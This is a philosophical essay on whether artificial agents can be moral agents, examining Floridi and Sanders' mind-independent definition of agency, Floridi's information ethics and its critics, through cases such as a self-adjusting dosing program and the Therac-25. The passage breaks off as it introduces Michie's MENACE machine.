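# Mindless Morality and Ontocentric Ethics: Can Artificial Agents Be Moral Agents?

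## Moral agents, moral patients and the human-centred view

Moral agency is the capacity to be a source of morally good or bad action. Philosophers have traditionally attributed it almost exclusively to adult human beings, but since about 2000 they have argued over whether artificial agents can have it too. An artificial agent is a human-made system, such as a program or a robot, that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that such a system can be a moral agent without having mental states, free will or responsibility for what it does. Their critics reply that moral agency requires at least some of these.

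Suppose a hospital lets a program control patients' doses of a blood thinner. The program reads each patient's test results, adjusts the infusion pump and revises its own dosing rules based on past outcomes. One night it raises a woman's dose and she bleeds to death. No doctor approved the change, and the engineers who wrote the program could not have predicted it.

The overdose caused the woman's death, and the program set the dose. If there was a wrong, she suffered it. It is much harder to say whether anyone acted, as a doctor does in prescribing a drug, or whether a machine merely did something, as a falling roof tile does. It is also unclear whom her family may blame. When a doctor misjudges a dose, the same person caused the harm, acted and may be blamed, which is probably why ordinary speech seldom separates these questions.

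### Agents and patients

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong or benefit, and to which they therefore owe some consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. If a driver runs over a dog, someone can complain on the dog's behalf, whatever the owner feels, but if the driver crushes a bicycle, only the owner has a complaint. One common test for moral status is whether the entity has interests. *Moral Status* argues that morality does not protect paintings and cars for their own sake because they have no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for them.

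Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes moral agents as actors and moral patients as recipients. To show why the difference matters, Semler gives an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did something wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being.

Most adults are both agents and patients. Infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and at least some animals are, on the usual view, patients only. We can wrong a baby, but a baby who pulls a lamp down on somebody's head has not wronged them. Few philosophers have taken seriously the idea of an agent that is not a patient. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule it out, and warns that assuming from the start that every agent must be a patient would beg the question. The dosing program looks like a candidate because it can kill, yet it is hard to think of anything one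 could do to it that would be bad for it.

Part of the dispute over moral agency is about what the term means. Semler counts eight things that philosophers have meant by it, among them having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters and being answerable to others. Something might have a few of these and lack the rest. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as comparatively uncontroversial that whatever is subject to moral standards is also accountable, or morally responsible, under them. Anyone who accepts this will probably conclude that the dosing program in the hospital case is not a moral agent, since blaming a program seems pointless. Floridi and Sanders do not accept it. They separate whether an agent's actions are good or evil from whether the agent is responsible for them, and most of their argument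 depends on this distinction.

### Mental states and consciousness

On the standard account, a moral agent must have mental states, and usually freedom too. These mental states are intentional states, meaning states that are about something, and they include beliefs and desires as well as intentions. A nurse's belief that a vial holds saline is about the vial, and it is false if the vial holds something else. Her desire to ease a man's pain is about his pain. Her intention to give him the injection at noon goes further than the desire, since it commits her to a plan. These states explain her action and change the moral verdict on it. Suppose the injection kills him. She made a mistake if she thought the vial held saline, but she committed murder if she knew it held poison and wanted him dead.

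It is debatable whether the dosing program has anything of the kind. It stores a number that stands for the woman's clotting time, and the number can be wrong, as a belief can, so one might conclude that the program represents the state of her blood. But one might equally say that the number is about her blood only because engineers and doctors read it that way.

The word "consciousness" covers at least two things, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it feels like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Access consciousness is the availability of information for direct use in reasoning, speech and the control of action.

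Phenomenal and access consciousness mostly go together in people, but Block described cases meant to show one without the other. Someone deep in conversation may realise at noon that a drill has been hammering in the street for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the opposite case, Block started from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there well above chance. He then imagined a patient who has learned to do this without prompting. The patient knows that there is a cross on the left and can use that knowledge, but has no visual experience of the cross. A machine with only access consciousness would be in that condition about everything. One of the main disagreements among recent writers is whether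 such a machine could still be a moral agent.

### Senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and versions of his list are still in use. The hospital case shows why these distinctions matter.

The program is causally responsible for the woman's death, as a storm may be responsible for a shipwreck, but this sense of responsibility implies no criticism. The chief pharmacist has role responsibility because safe dosing is part of the job, as it was before anything went wrong. The hospital may be liable, meaning that a court can make it pay, and the law sometimes imposes liability even when nobody was at fault. A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to reproach or punish them for what happened. All the other kinds of responsibility can be present without anyone being blameworthy. When philosophers write of "moral responsibility"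 without qualification, they generally mean blameworthiness and praiseworthiness.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have chosen freely. Computers can complicate each condition. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six people over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and an inadequate response to earlier accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to safety, that she tended to ignore them.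 Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

That machine ran fixed instructions. It was difficult to find someone to blame, but the only candidates were the people who had built, sold and used it. Some philosophers suspect that when a program revises its own rules, there may be no one to blame.

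### Descartes and Kant

The anthropocentric, or human-centred, view uses human beings as the standard for deciding who counts as a moral agent, a moral patient or both. Its account of moral agents has two main historical sources, which rest on different arguments.

Followers of Aristotle had explained the life and movement of animals by a lower kind of soul. Descartes denied that animals have any soul. He regarded them as very well-made machines, and so had to explain everything they do by the arrangement and motion of their parts. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he conceded that nobody could tell a good mechanical monkey from a real one, but he offered two tests that would expose a mechanical human being. It could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because it would lack reason, which can be used on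 any occasion, and would need a special arrangement of parts for each one.

Conversational software now does much of what the first test ruled out, but the framing has lasted better than the tests. Floridi and Sanders say the habit of asking whether a candidate agent has mental states, feelings and emotions goes back to Montaigne and Descartes, and they present their own approach as a way to avoid that question.

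In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant argues that everything in nature works according to laws, as a stone does when it falls, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. He calls this capacity a will. His example is a man short of money who considers borrowing some on a promise he knows he cannot keep. If the man asks what would follow if everyone in difficulties did the same, he will see that nobody would believe such promises any longer, so the rule would destroy the practice it depends on. For Kant, a moral agent is a being that can reason in something like this way and act on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that a rational will is also free, in the sense that it is the author of the law that binds it.

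Kant distinguished moral commands from rules of skill, which only tell someone how to reach an end already chosen. He remarks that a physician's rules for curing a man and a poisoner's rules for killing him are of equal value as means to their ends. A program that finds the best route to a target its engineers picked seems to have only skill. The Kantian case against the dosing program therefore looks strong, and stronger than the Cartesian one, because it does not depend on finding a task at which the machine must fail.

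But the test is rationality, and species does not enter into it. Kant writes of "man and generally any rational being". His view came out human-centred because human beings were the only examples to hand. A Kantian who wants to exclude all machines has to show that they lack reason or freedom, and cannot simply point out that they are not human. (Deborah Johnson's five conditions of action, from 2006, are an attempt to say what computers lack.)

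Kant also used rationality to decide who counts as a moral patient, so agents and patients form a single class. Rational beings are persons, whom nobody may treat merely as means. Beings without reason have only relative value, and he calls them things. Cruelty to a dog is still wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, because it may breed habits that lead us to mistreat human beings.

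### How the class of patients grew

Kant's second boundary gave way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) distinguishes two forms of anthropocentrism. In the strong form, only human beings have intrinsic value, meaning value as ends, apart from any use. In the weak form, other things have it too, but humans have so much more that their interests nearly always take priority. In the 1960s Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* described how pesticides build up through the food web, and the historian Lynn White traced the ecological crisis to the Christian teaching that nature exists for human use. These works made the environment a moral issue but did not show that anything in it matters for its own sake, since one can oppose a pesticide such as DDT entirely for the sake of people.

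In 1973, the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last human alive after a catastrophe making sure that every other living thing will die too. This harms no human interests, because no humans will remain. Routley expected readers to find the act wrong anyway, and concluded that the things it destroys have intrinsic value. The argument depends on that intuition. A defender of the human-centred view can reject it, or can say that the act reveals an ugly character without wronging anything.

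How far the class of moral patients should expand depends on the criterion for membership. Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Peter Singer from the 1970s, used sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. By this criterion, many animals are moral patients, but trees and rivers matter only through their effects on sentient beings. Tom Regan argued in 1983 that any animal that is the "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future, has a right to respectful treatment, even if violating that right would benefit others.

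In work from 1981 and 1986, Paul Taylor defended biocentrism, the view that a living thing doesn't need a mind to have moral worth. He argued that all organisms, even microbes, have equal worth because each has a good of its own that others can promote or damage. Critics reply that a biological good is a matter of fact and creates no moral claim on anyone. For example, nobody has a duty to provide the conditions in which HIV flourishes. J. Baird Callicott, following the forester Aldo Leopold, placed value in the biotic community as a whole rather than in individual organisms. His first version seemed to permit culling people as well as deer if the community needed it, and he later revised it.

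While the class of moral patients grew, the class of moral agents changed little. For example, in 1972, when the Sierra Club was in court to stop Walt Disney Enterprises from building a resort in California's Mineral King Valley, Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have legal standing at least equal to a corporation's. Groups like the Sierra Club could then represent them, and they could receive compensation for injury. This would have recognised a forest as something others could harm, without treating it as capable of wrongdoing. Likewise, Regan's animals and Taylor's microbes have claims on us but no duties. The main expansion of the class of moral agents came from philosophers who argued, from the late 1970s, that a corporation can be one, though a corporation still relies on people to do its thinking.

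Floridi's information ethics, which he set out from 1999, extended the class of moral patients to its limit by giving some moral worth to everything that exists. On that theory, a machine is a patient because it exists. Floridi and Sanders treat whether it is also an agent as a separate question. They write that an artificial agent can be acted upon for good or evil, and can also perform good or evil actions. People who ask about the moral standing of machines often want to know whether a system can be wronged, for example whether it can suffer or whether it would be wrong to switch it off. An answer would not settle the hospital case. A robot that felt pain but could not weigh a reason would be in the same position as an infant, and the dosing program might be a source of evil whether or not anybody could wrong it.

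## 1999–2003: An ethics that gives moral worth to everything that exists

Information ethics began as an attempt to give computer ethics a foundation. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer ethicists mostly studied cases, such as break-ins, software theft and lost privacy, and recommended policies for them. Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, complained that other philosophers looked down on the subject as "Carpentry Ethics", a professional code with nothing to teach about right and wrong in general. He thought the field had no good reply because it had borrowed theories that did not fit.

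His main example is the hacker. A Kantian asks whether everyone could act on the hacker's rule, but a hacker who regards break-ins as a game may be glad for everyone to join in. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have to trace often invisible effects through very large networks. Contractualists derive morality from rules that self-interested people would accept, but a skilled hacker who is unlikely to get caught has little reason to accept any.

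Floridi concluded that these theories focus on the wrong part of a moral situation. Virtue ethics concentrates on the person who acts, while Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists concentrate on the action. Medical and environmental ethics start from the patient, meaning whoever or whatever the action affects. Floridi thought computer ethics does too, because so many of its case studies are about what happens to information. He therefore argued that it should become a theory centred on the patient, with information in that role.

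The word "information" takes on a broader meaning here. In *Ética de la Información, su Naturaleza y Alcance*, Floridi surveys narrower kinds of information ethics, which deal with information that people use, produce or interfere with, typically in informed consent, libel and hacking. They all treat information as content held in something like a file or a sentence. His own theory treats information as a way of describing anything that exists. Just as a chemist can describe a woman as 70 per cent water, one can describe her as a structured body of data. An ethics of information then covers everything, and much depends on whether the reasons for taking care of a medical record also apply to a stone.

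### Moral action in the language of programming

The model comes from object-oriented programming, in which an object is a package of data and the procedures that act on them. Floridi's *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2003) explains the idea with a pawn in chess. The pawn's data include its colour and position, and its procedures are the rules for moving, capturing and promotion. The wooden piece is only a placeholder, so if it goes missing, the players can use a cork instead and continue the same game.

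The model treats the agent and the patient of a moral action as objects, and the action as a message, or a series of messages, from the agent to the patient. The message changes the patient's state in a way that depends partly on the patient's procedures. The model also includes the agent's outlook (values, prejudices and memories), the facts available to the agent, the immediate situation, and the infosphere. The infosphere is the whole environment of informational entities, with their properties, processes and relations. It includes rivers and people as well as databases.

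In the hospital case, the dosing program, the pump and the woman are all objects, and the raised dose is a message. This description leaves out most of what her family would care about, but Floridi does not claim that a person is only information. He uses the term "level of abstraction" for the set of observable features one chooses to describe a system. One can describe a woman called Mary as that particular person, a human being, an animal or a physical body. Each description omits more detail than the last and fits more things, and the informational description omits the most detail.

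The model alone implies nothing about morality, just as listing all of a warehouse's stock in one format doesn't show that any of it matters.

### Minimal worth, entropy and the four principles

Floridi's moral claim, which he calls the ontological equality principle, is that everything that exists has a right, just by existing, to go on existing and to develop in a way that suits its nature. This right is initially equal for all things, but stronger claims can override it. He extends it to paintings, stars, stones, the dead and people not yet born. Beyond this minimum, things differ in dignity. Responsible agents have the most, because only they can understand the infosphere and set out to improve it. He lists human beings, angels, gods and "full-AI robots" as such agents.

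A theory like this needs an account of harm that applies to stones. Floridi calls such harm entropy, meaning the destruction, pollution or impoverishment of informational entities. Entropy in this sense concerns meaning and content. Burning the only copy of a poem increases it, and filling an archive with forgeries presumably does too. In physics, by contrast, entropy is a kind of disorder in matter and energy, and in the mathematical theory of communication it is a quantity that doesn't depend on what a message means.

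Floridi drew up a tentative list of 27 properties that make the infosphere possible or help it flourish, including safety, accuracy, richness and order. For most of them he also named the corresponding form of entropy. Applying the list takes considerable judgement, because it includes both confidentiality, which disclosure damages, and dissemination, which secrecy damages. A nurse deciding whether to release a patient's record will do some damage either way, and the list gives no way to determine which is worse.

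The duties of a moral agent follow from four principles, here in paraphrase:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy.
2. Remove entropy.
3. Promote the welfare of information by extending, improving and enriching the infosphere.

Breaking a lower-numbered principle is worse than breaking a higher-numbered one, so causing entropy is worse than failing to prevent it, and failing to enrich anything is the mildest fault. An action deserves unreserved praise only if it respects principle 0 and satisfies at least one of the others. Floridi admits that most actions we call good fail this test because they destroy something. We call them good because they improve the infosphere on balance.

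This balancing is hard to reconcile with Floridi's claim that no increase in entropy is ever morally justified, even an unavoidable one. He wants to rule out the idea that enough later happiness could redeem the torture of a child, and he counts this as an advantage over consequentialism. But a surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg also destroys something, and it would be odd to say that nothing could justify the amputation. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, Floridi (2009) leans towards the balancing, writing that we cannot avoid doing some evil but can still be good agents if we do more good than evil.

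### The boy in the scrapyard

Floridi tests the theory with the example of a boy playing alone in a dump that nobody visits. The boy throws stones at abandoned cars, smashing their windscreens and lights, and enjoys himself enormously. Nobody wants the cars or ever will. Floridi expects most people to feel that the boy is doing something mildly wrong, and he asks which theory can explain why.

The boy's pleasure adds to the happiness in the world, so a consequentialist should approve. Kant's ban on treating persons merely as means does not apply, because no other person is present, and the boy would happily let anyone join in. A virtue ethicist can warn that the game will spoil his character. Floridi replies that we would have no reason to expect this unless we already thought the game was wrong.

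Under the four principles, a windscreen has a minimal claim to go on existing as what it is. By smashing it, the boy causes entropy and breaks principle 0, which is the worst kind of breach. He prevents no entropy, removes none and enriches nothing. A stronger claim could override the windscreen's. For example, a mechanic who stripped the same cars for parts would also destroy them, but other vehicles would run again as a result. Someone who heard a child trapped inside one could break as many windows as necessary to free the child. The boy's only reason is fun, which he could have had by building something. His game is therefore wrong, even though the windscreen's claim is minimal.

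Like Routley's last man, the case depends on an intuition, and anyone who thinks the boy does nothing wrong can ignore it. Floridi also helps his rivals when he writes that we blame the boy for his lack of care for the objects. A virtue ethicist can agree, since carelessness may be a fault in itself, whatever its later effect on the boy and whether or not windscreens have moral worth. If a hailstorm broke the same windscreens, it would cause the same entropy, but few people would feel that anything regrettable had happened.

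### From Kant to everything that exists

Floridi's *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?* (1999) first set out the argument for intrinsic worth, and the 2003 article develops it. The argument begins with Kant's view that only rational beings have dignity. In its example, Mary has been irreversibly brain-dead since birth, so she is not free or rational and never will be.

A Kantian could accept that Mary deserves no respect, but then anyone could take her organs without raising a moral question. A Kantian might say that it is logically possible for her to be free, but this is also true of a chicken. Another possible reply is that her human nature gives her a potential for freedom. Floridi answers that people can lose a potential, as a man who loses his legs loses the potential to run a marathon. Finally, a Kantian could say that Mary would have been free if things had gone normally.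 This shows that she would have deserved respect then, but leaves open whether she deserves any now.

Floridi's solution uses a distinction from programming, between attributes that belong specifically to one class of objects and attributes that the class inherits from a wider one. Freedom belongs specifically to persons, but persons inherit being alive from the class of organisms. Mary has lost her freedom and kept her life, so her remaining worth must rest on what she inherits. Her corpse will not even be alive, yet it will still deserve some respect, as Hector's body did in the *Iliad* when Achilles dragged it behind his chariot. Life therefore cannot be the minimum either. The most general attribute left is being an informational entity, and everything that exists has it. Only a logical contradiction, such as a round square, has no worth at all. (The philosopher David Gunkel later objected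 that even a circle this wide has a centre and an outside.)

Mary's case challenges the view that all moral worth depends on reason, but it shows only that something besides reason matters, which might be sentience or her relation to other people. Floridi suggests respecting her as a living organism capable of feelings, but this is a slip, because a brain-dead person has none. Hector's corpse is even weaker evidence, because respect for it may be respect for the man he was, or for his father Priam, who came to beg for the body.

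Floridi also rewrites Paul Taylor's argument for the worth of all living things. He replaces Taylor's benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, which can also happen to a database or to the giant Buddha statues at Bamiyan. He then requires that the thing's existence be good, and asserts that every existing thing meets this condition. This assertion is very nearly the conclusion, because a reader who doubts that stones have any worth will also doubt that it is good in itself for each of them to exist.

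Floridi does offer a thought experiment in support. Two worlds are identical except that somebody has destroyed a unique database in one of them. He thinks the other world is slightly better because it contains more. Many readers will probably agree, but it is hard to imagine a unique database without also imagining someone who might one day want to consult it.

### Artificial evil

Philosophers have traditionally divided evil into moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as floods and earthquakes. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders point out that the boundary shifts as people become able to prevent more harm. A death from smallpox was once a natural evil, but today it would be a moral one. Technology might eventually turn all natural evil into moral evil, but they argue that it also produces a new kind, which they call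 artificial evil. This is harm that comes from a human-made agent and is neither a natural disaster nor, at least in some cases, a human wrong.

Under their definition, an action is evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages whatever it acts on, regardless of what the agent intended, and even if the agent had no mind. Their example is a computer-based monitor that reboots during surgery because its software conflicts with other programs, which puts the patient at greater risk.

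One objection is that people made the monitor, so artificial evil is really human wrongdoing. Floridi and Sanders accept this for artificial things that do not control their own behaviour, such as traffic and pollution. They reject it for autonomous ones, such as robots and software viruses, whose makers they compare to parents. We may partly blame parents for what a child does, but we do not normally treat the child's wrongdoing as theirs. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not explain in chess terms how it played. Floridi and Sanders conclude that nobody is to blame for some evil. They compare the machine itself to a pet, which can do many kinds of harm but has too little intention, intelligence and freedom to be responsible.

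The monitor is a poor example of artificial evil because somebody could have tested the programs together, and by the reasoning about smallpox, a preventable failure is a moral evil. The comparison with parents is also weak. Children grow up and become responsible for what they do, which programs don't, and dog owners often do have to answer for their dogs. The dosing program in the hospital case fits the category better because its engineers could not have predicted the change, though someone still decided to connect it to the pump. The term "artificial evil" is still useful for saying where a harm came from, but it doesn't settle who is to blame or whether the program is a moral agent. The minimal worth that the program shares with stones doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent either.

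Floridi and Sanders add that an artificial agent can be the victim of evil, and they try to make this mathematically precise. They define the state of a computer system as the values of all its data, including its software. An "entropy structure" ranks these states from better to worse. An action turns a state S₁ into a state S₂. The action is good if S₂ is never worse than S₁, and evil if S₂ is worse in even one case. Given a ranking, one can prove whether an action is good or evil.

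The authors acknowledge that the ranking comes from human judgement. Deleting data may be the work of a virus or a useful way to free up storage, and someone must decide what is worth keeping before the mathematics can be used to distinguish the two. The test is also so strict that an ordinary "save" command would probably fail it, since saving can overwrite a file that somebody needed.

### Objections and replies

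Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, doubted that computer ethics needed a new theory. In Siponen's view, a hacker who does not understand what a break-in does to other people needs education before any ethical theory can help. Once he understands, he can use Kant's test, because he would not want strangers reading his own e-mail. Siponen also suspected that information ethics might weaken people's sense of responsibility by counting machines as responsible agents. Deborah Johnson, whom Floridi and Sanders quote, had already described the moral problems of computing as new species of traditional ones.

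In 2003, Floridi had considered the related worry that if stronger claims always override minimal worth, the theory may be true but will never affect what anyone should do. He answered that stronger claims are not always present, that ethical theories often complement each other, and that people who design digital environments especially need this one. He also conceded that the theory would prove its value only if its applications produced useful results. In 2009, when another critic asked whether it could help with everyday moral problems, Floridi said that this would take actual work in the field.

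Siponen's argument is the more convincing one in this exchange. The scrapyard example excludes all the stronger claims, but only because it is somewhat contrived. Floridi's theory probably works best when applied to privacy. In one example, a husband reads his wife's diary without permission and finds only memories of their love. Floridi holds that he has wronged her, although no harm comes of it, because a person's information is part of the person. This is an attractive account of what is wrong with snooping, but it treats the intrusion as an injury to the wife, whose moral worth nobody doubted, so it does not depend on stones having moral worth too.

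Capurro (2008) raised a deeper disagreement in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, denying that value is a property of things. He argued that things acquire value through their place in the lives of beings who value them, so a diamond by itself is worth nothing. Human beings, in his view, are beyond any price because they do the valuing. He called the idea of a permanent informational ecosystem a Platonic fantasy. He also thought that nobody could follow the four principles, which seem to make deleting spam wrong and to require us to prevent our own deaths.

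In a published reply, which Capurro quotes at length, Floridi said that to value something may be to recognise a value it already has. He asked whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. This is a good question, but it is about a person, and Capurro already held that persons have a worth that does not depend on anyone valuing them. It does not show that a diamond would be worth anything in a universe with nobody in it, so the objection to intrinsic value in things stands.

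The complaint about spam is weaker, because minimal worth can be overridden by stronger claims. Floridi says we must destroy a biological virus for the sake of everything else, and spam can hardly deserve more protection than a virus. He could also answer with the 2003 article's claim that only messages can be evil, while an object is at worst worthless. Capurro finds this distinction unclear, and spam does seem to be both a message that one person sends and an object that another has to store.

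Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, is the most sympathetic of these critics, but his criticism is the most damaging. He accepts the argument against Kant and agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect. But he argues that we can respect a thing for reasons other than its intrinsic worth. We respect other people's property for its owners' sake and a flag for what it stands for. We may respect a rock or an old painting for what it means to people now and in the future. Even if organisms, rocks and paintings all had intrinsic worth, each might have it for a different reason, so it would not follow that lint has it too. Brey proposes keeping the duty of respect and basing it on the value that things have for persons or animals.

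In his 2009 replies to other critics, Floridi answers this kind of objection by shifting the burden of proof, so that everything deserves respect until someone shows that it does not. He compares this to the rule of logic that allows one to assert P if not-P is false. But that rule requires a proof that not-P is false, and the lack of a proof that stones are worthless does not prove that they have worth. Brey's account also makes this presumption of respect unnecessary, because it explains the respect people already feel for rocks and paintings without extending it to everything.

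Floridi offers a further foundation for this ethics, which he calls the ontic trust. In English law, a trustee looks after property that a donor has handed over for the benefit of others. Floridi suggests that agents stand in a similar relation to the world. Past and current generations are the donors, living agents are the trustees, and all current and future agents and patients are the beneficiaries. This picture of stewardship is appealing and could be used to argue for preserving almost anything. However, the property in this trust is the whole of reality, so every patient is both part of the property and a beneficiary. A house held in trust does not benefit from the trustee's care in the way the heirs do. Counting a stone as a beneficiary assumes that things can go well or badly for it, which Brey and Capurro deny. The analogy therefore does not prove that something deserves respect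 just because it exists.

Some critics say that the theory is too demanding. Floridi replies that living a good life may be as difficult as winning an Olympic gold medal. That is a fair answer, since a duty can be very difficult to fulfil and still be a duty.

A more serious objection is that the theory gives no guidance. Brey argues that if things have worth simply as informational entities, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and Shakespeare no more than pulp fiction. Any further worth would have to come from another theory. Floridi, answering a similar charge from John Barker, says that this is like inferring that all physical things are the same size because they all have some size. In his view, entities are equal only in their minimum worth. Above that minimum, an entity's status rises with its contribution to the welfare of the infosphere, which people must judge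 by practical wisdom, without a formula.

This ranking deals with the case of toxic waste, and many respectable theories also rely on judgement. But Mary, brain-dead from birth, contributes almost nothing to the infosphere, so she would rank near the bottom, even though Floridi uses her case to argue that Kant neglected her. Floridi could rank her by the capacities of human beings in general, as the 1999 article does when it grades whole classes of entities, but he criticised Kant partly for respecting Mary only as a member of a class.

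## 2004: A definition of moral agent that needs no mind

Information ethics widened the class of moral patients as far as possible but left the class of moral agents roughly unchanged. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders tried to widen the class of agents too, by defining a moral agent without mentioning minds and then arguing that some machines fit the definition. Floridi (2013) restated the argument in *The Ethics of Information* and tied it more closely to entropy, which causes problems.

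### The classes A and P

Floridi calls the class of moral agents A and the class of moral patients P. A contains whatever can in principle be the source of a moral action, and P whatever can in principle receive one. Two such classes can stand in only five relations:

1. A and P have exactly the same members. Kant thought so, and Floridi calls this the standard position.
2. Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents. Environmental ethicists who count animals or plants as patients generally hold this view.
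3. Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients.
4. Some things are both, some are only agents and some are only patients.
5. Nothing is both.

Floridi dismisses the fifth relation as "utterly unrealistic". The third and fourth require an agent that nobody can wrong or benefit, and his only example is a supernatural being like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by it. The dosing program in the hospital case is a more ordinary candidate, but Floridi can ignore it because his theory counts the program as a patient.

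Floridi complains that the two classes have diverged. Secular philosophers removed gods and angels from A while environmentalists were enlarging P. He says this has enormously increased the individual's moral responsibility, presumably because the same few agents have far more to look after. Business ethicists did admit companies to A, but only as collections of people, who remain the real source of action "like ghosts in the legal machine". He thinks this still leaves out software that acts independently of its makers.

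None of this is a reason to admit software to A. If more of a town's residents turn out to need nursing, the town may want more nurses, but neither fact makes anyone a nurse. Mindless agents would also be poor additions to A, since somebody would have to supervise them.

The growth of P does at least provide a precedent. Philosophers once assumed that we could wrong only rational beings, and many now regard that assumption as a prejudice. The assumption that only beings with minds can act morally might be one too. But Bentham and Singer could point to animals' capacity for pain, which plainly bears on whether we can wrong them. Floridi and Sanders need an equally plain account of what it takes to act, and they can't get one from the size of P.

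The ontocentric theory of patients and the mindless theory of agents are independent. If everything that exists is in P, then A lies inside P, which rules out the last three relations but doesn't determine what A contains. One can grant every stone its minimal worth and still hold, with Kant, that only rational beings act. The picture of people as trustees of the world even suggests this combination. Conversely, someone who thinks that only human beings are patients can accept that the dosing program is an agent and did evil, because its victim was human. She doesn't have to accept that windscreens in a scrapyard have moral worth.

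### Describing a system at a level

People disagree about what an agent is, much as they disagree about what life or intelligence is. Floridi thinks they go wrong by looking for a definition before settling which features of a thing to consider. He admires how Alan Turing handled intelligence in 1950. Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation with an unseen partner, and asked what would count as intelligence there, without defining intelligence itself.

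The method of abstraction is meant to do this systematically, using terms from computer science. A typed variable is a symbol that can take only values of a declared kind, such as whole numbers. An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of the feature it represents. For example, a whole-number variable becomes an observable when someone specifies that it stands for a patient's pulse in beats per minute. Information ethics calls a choice of description a level of abstraction, which is formally a finite, non-empty set of observables. Describing a system at a given level produces a model of it.

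Floridi illustrates this with three people at a party who are discussing the same thing. Alice, a collector, mentions that it has an anti-theft device, lives in a garage and has had one owner. Bob, who tinkers, has noticed that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carol, an economist, talks about fuel consumption, resale value and the price of spare parts. An eavesdropper would guess that they mean a car, though it might be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Each of them describes it at a different level. If Dave joins in and considers everything that Alice and Bob consider, his level is "lower" than either of theirs, meaning that it includes more detail.

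Agents change, so the method also needs a way to describe change. At a given level, the state of a system at any moment is the set of values its observables have. A transition system consists of a non-empty set of states and a family of transitions, each taking the system from one state to another. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or produces output, and internal otherwise.

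Whether a transition is internal depends on the level of abstraction. If an observer records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, its fuel consumption or the time, an increase to 60 miles an hour looks internal, because nothing else in the record could have caused it. If the observer also records the accelerator's position, the same change becomes a response to the driver pressing it. Similarly, a change can look random at a level that omits whatever determined it.

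### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

At a very high level, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. Alice is an agent in this sense, and so is an earthquake. Floridi thinks that an earthquake can hardly be an agent and concludes that this level leaves out too much. The three criteria that he and Sanders add are, in the wording of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*:

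- interactivity, "response to stimulus by change of state";
- autonomy, the "ability to change state without stimulus";
- adaptability, the ability to change the transition rules by which the state changes.

The 2013 version says more about adaptability. An agent's interactions must be able to change its rules, so that it appears to learn from experience. None of the criteria mentions beliefs, desires or feelings.

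Floridi sorts some examples by which criteria they meet, to show what each criterion contributes. He analyzes the examples at the level of what an ordinary video camera would record in 30 seconds.

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None given |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
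| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice |

Only Alice is an agent. The rock fails the first test because the camera doesn't run long enough to show erosion. Over a few thousand years the rock would count as interactive.

The table is less helpful than it looks. Half a minute of film would rarely show anyone, including Alice, learning anything. The table classes the solar system as adaptable but not interactive, although on Floridi's definition a thing adapts through its interactions. A few pages later, Floridi classes an ordinary hospital thermostat as not adaptable. These may just be careless examples. But Floridi says the camera's level excludes whatever we already know about the things on film, and it is hard to see how anyone could fill in the table without that knowledge.

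His other examples are more convincing. An email filter receives messages, sorts them and learns what its user considers junk. A company deals with its staff and with other firms, reorganises itself and revises its strategy. An imaginary future thermostat monitors how patients are feeling and adjusts its own criteria for heating the ward. The dosing program is much like this thermostat, and it would clearly be autonomous if it did some of its work overnight, without new test results.

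### The matchbox machine

The difference between changing state and changing the rules is easiest to see in MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described the machine in 1961. It always plays first, as O.

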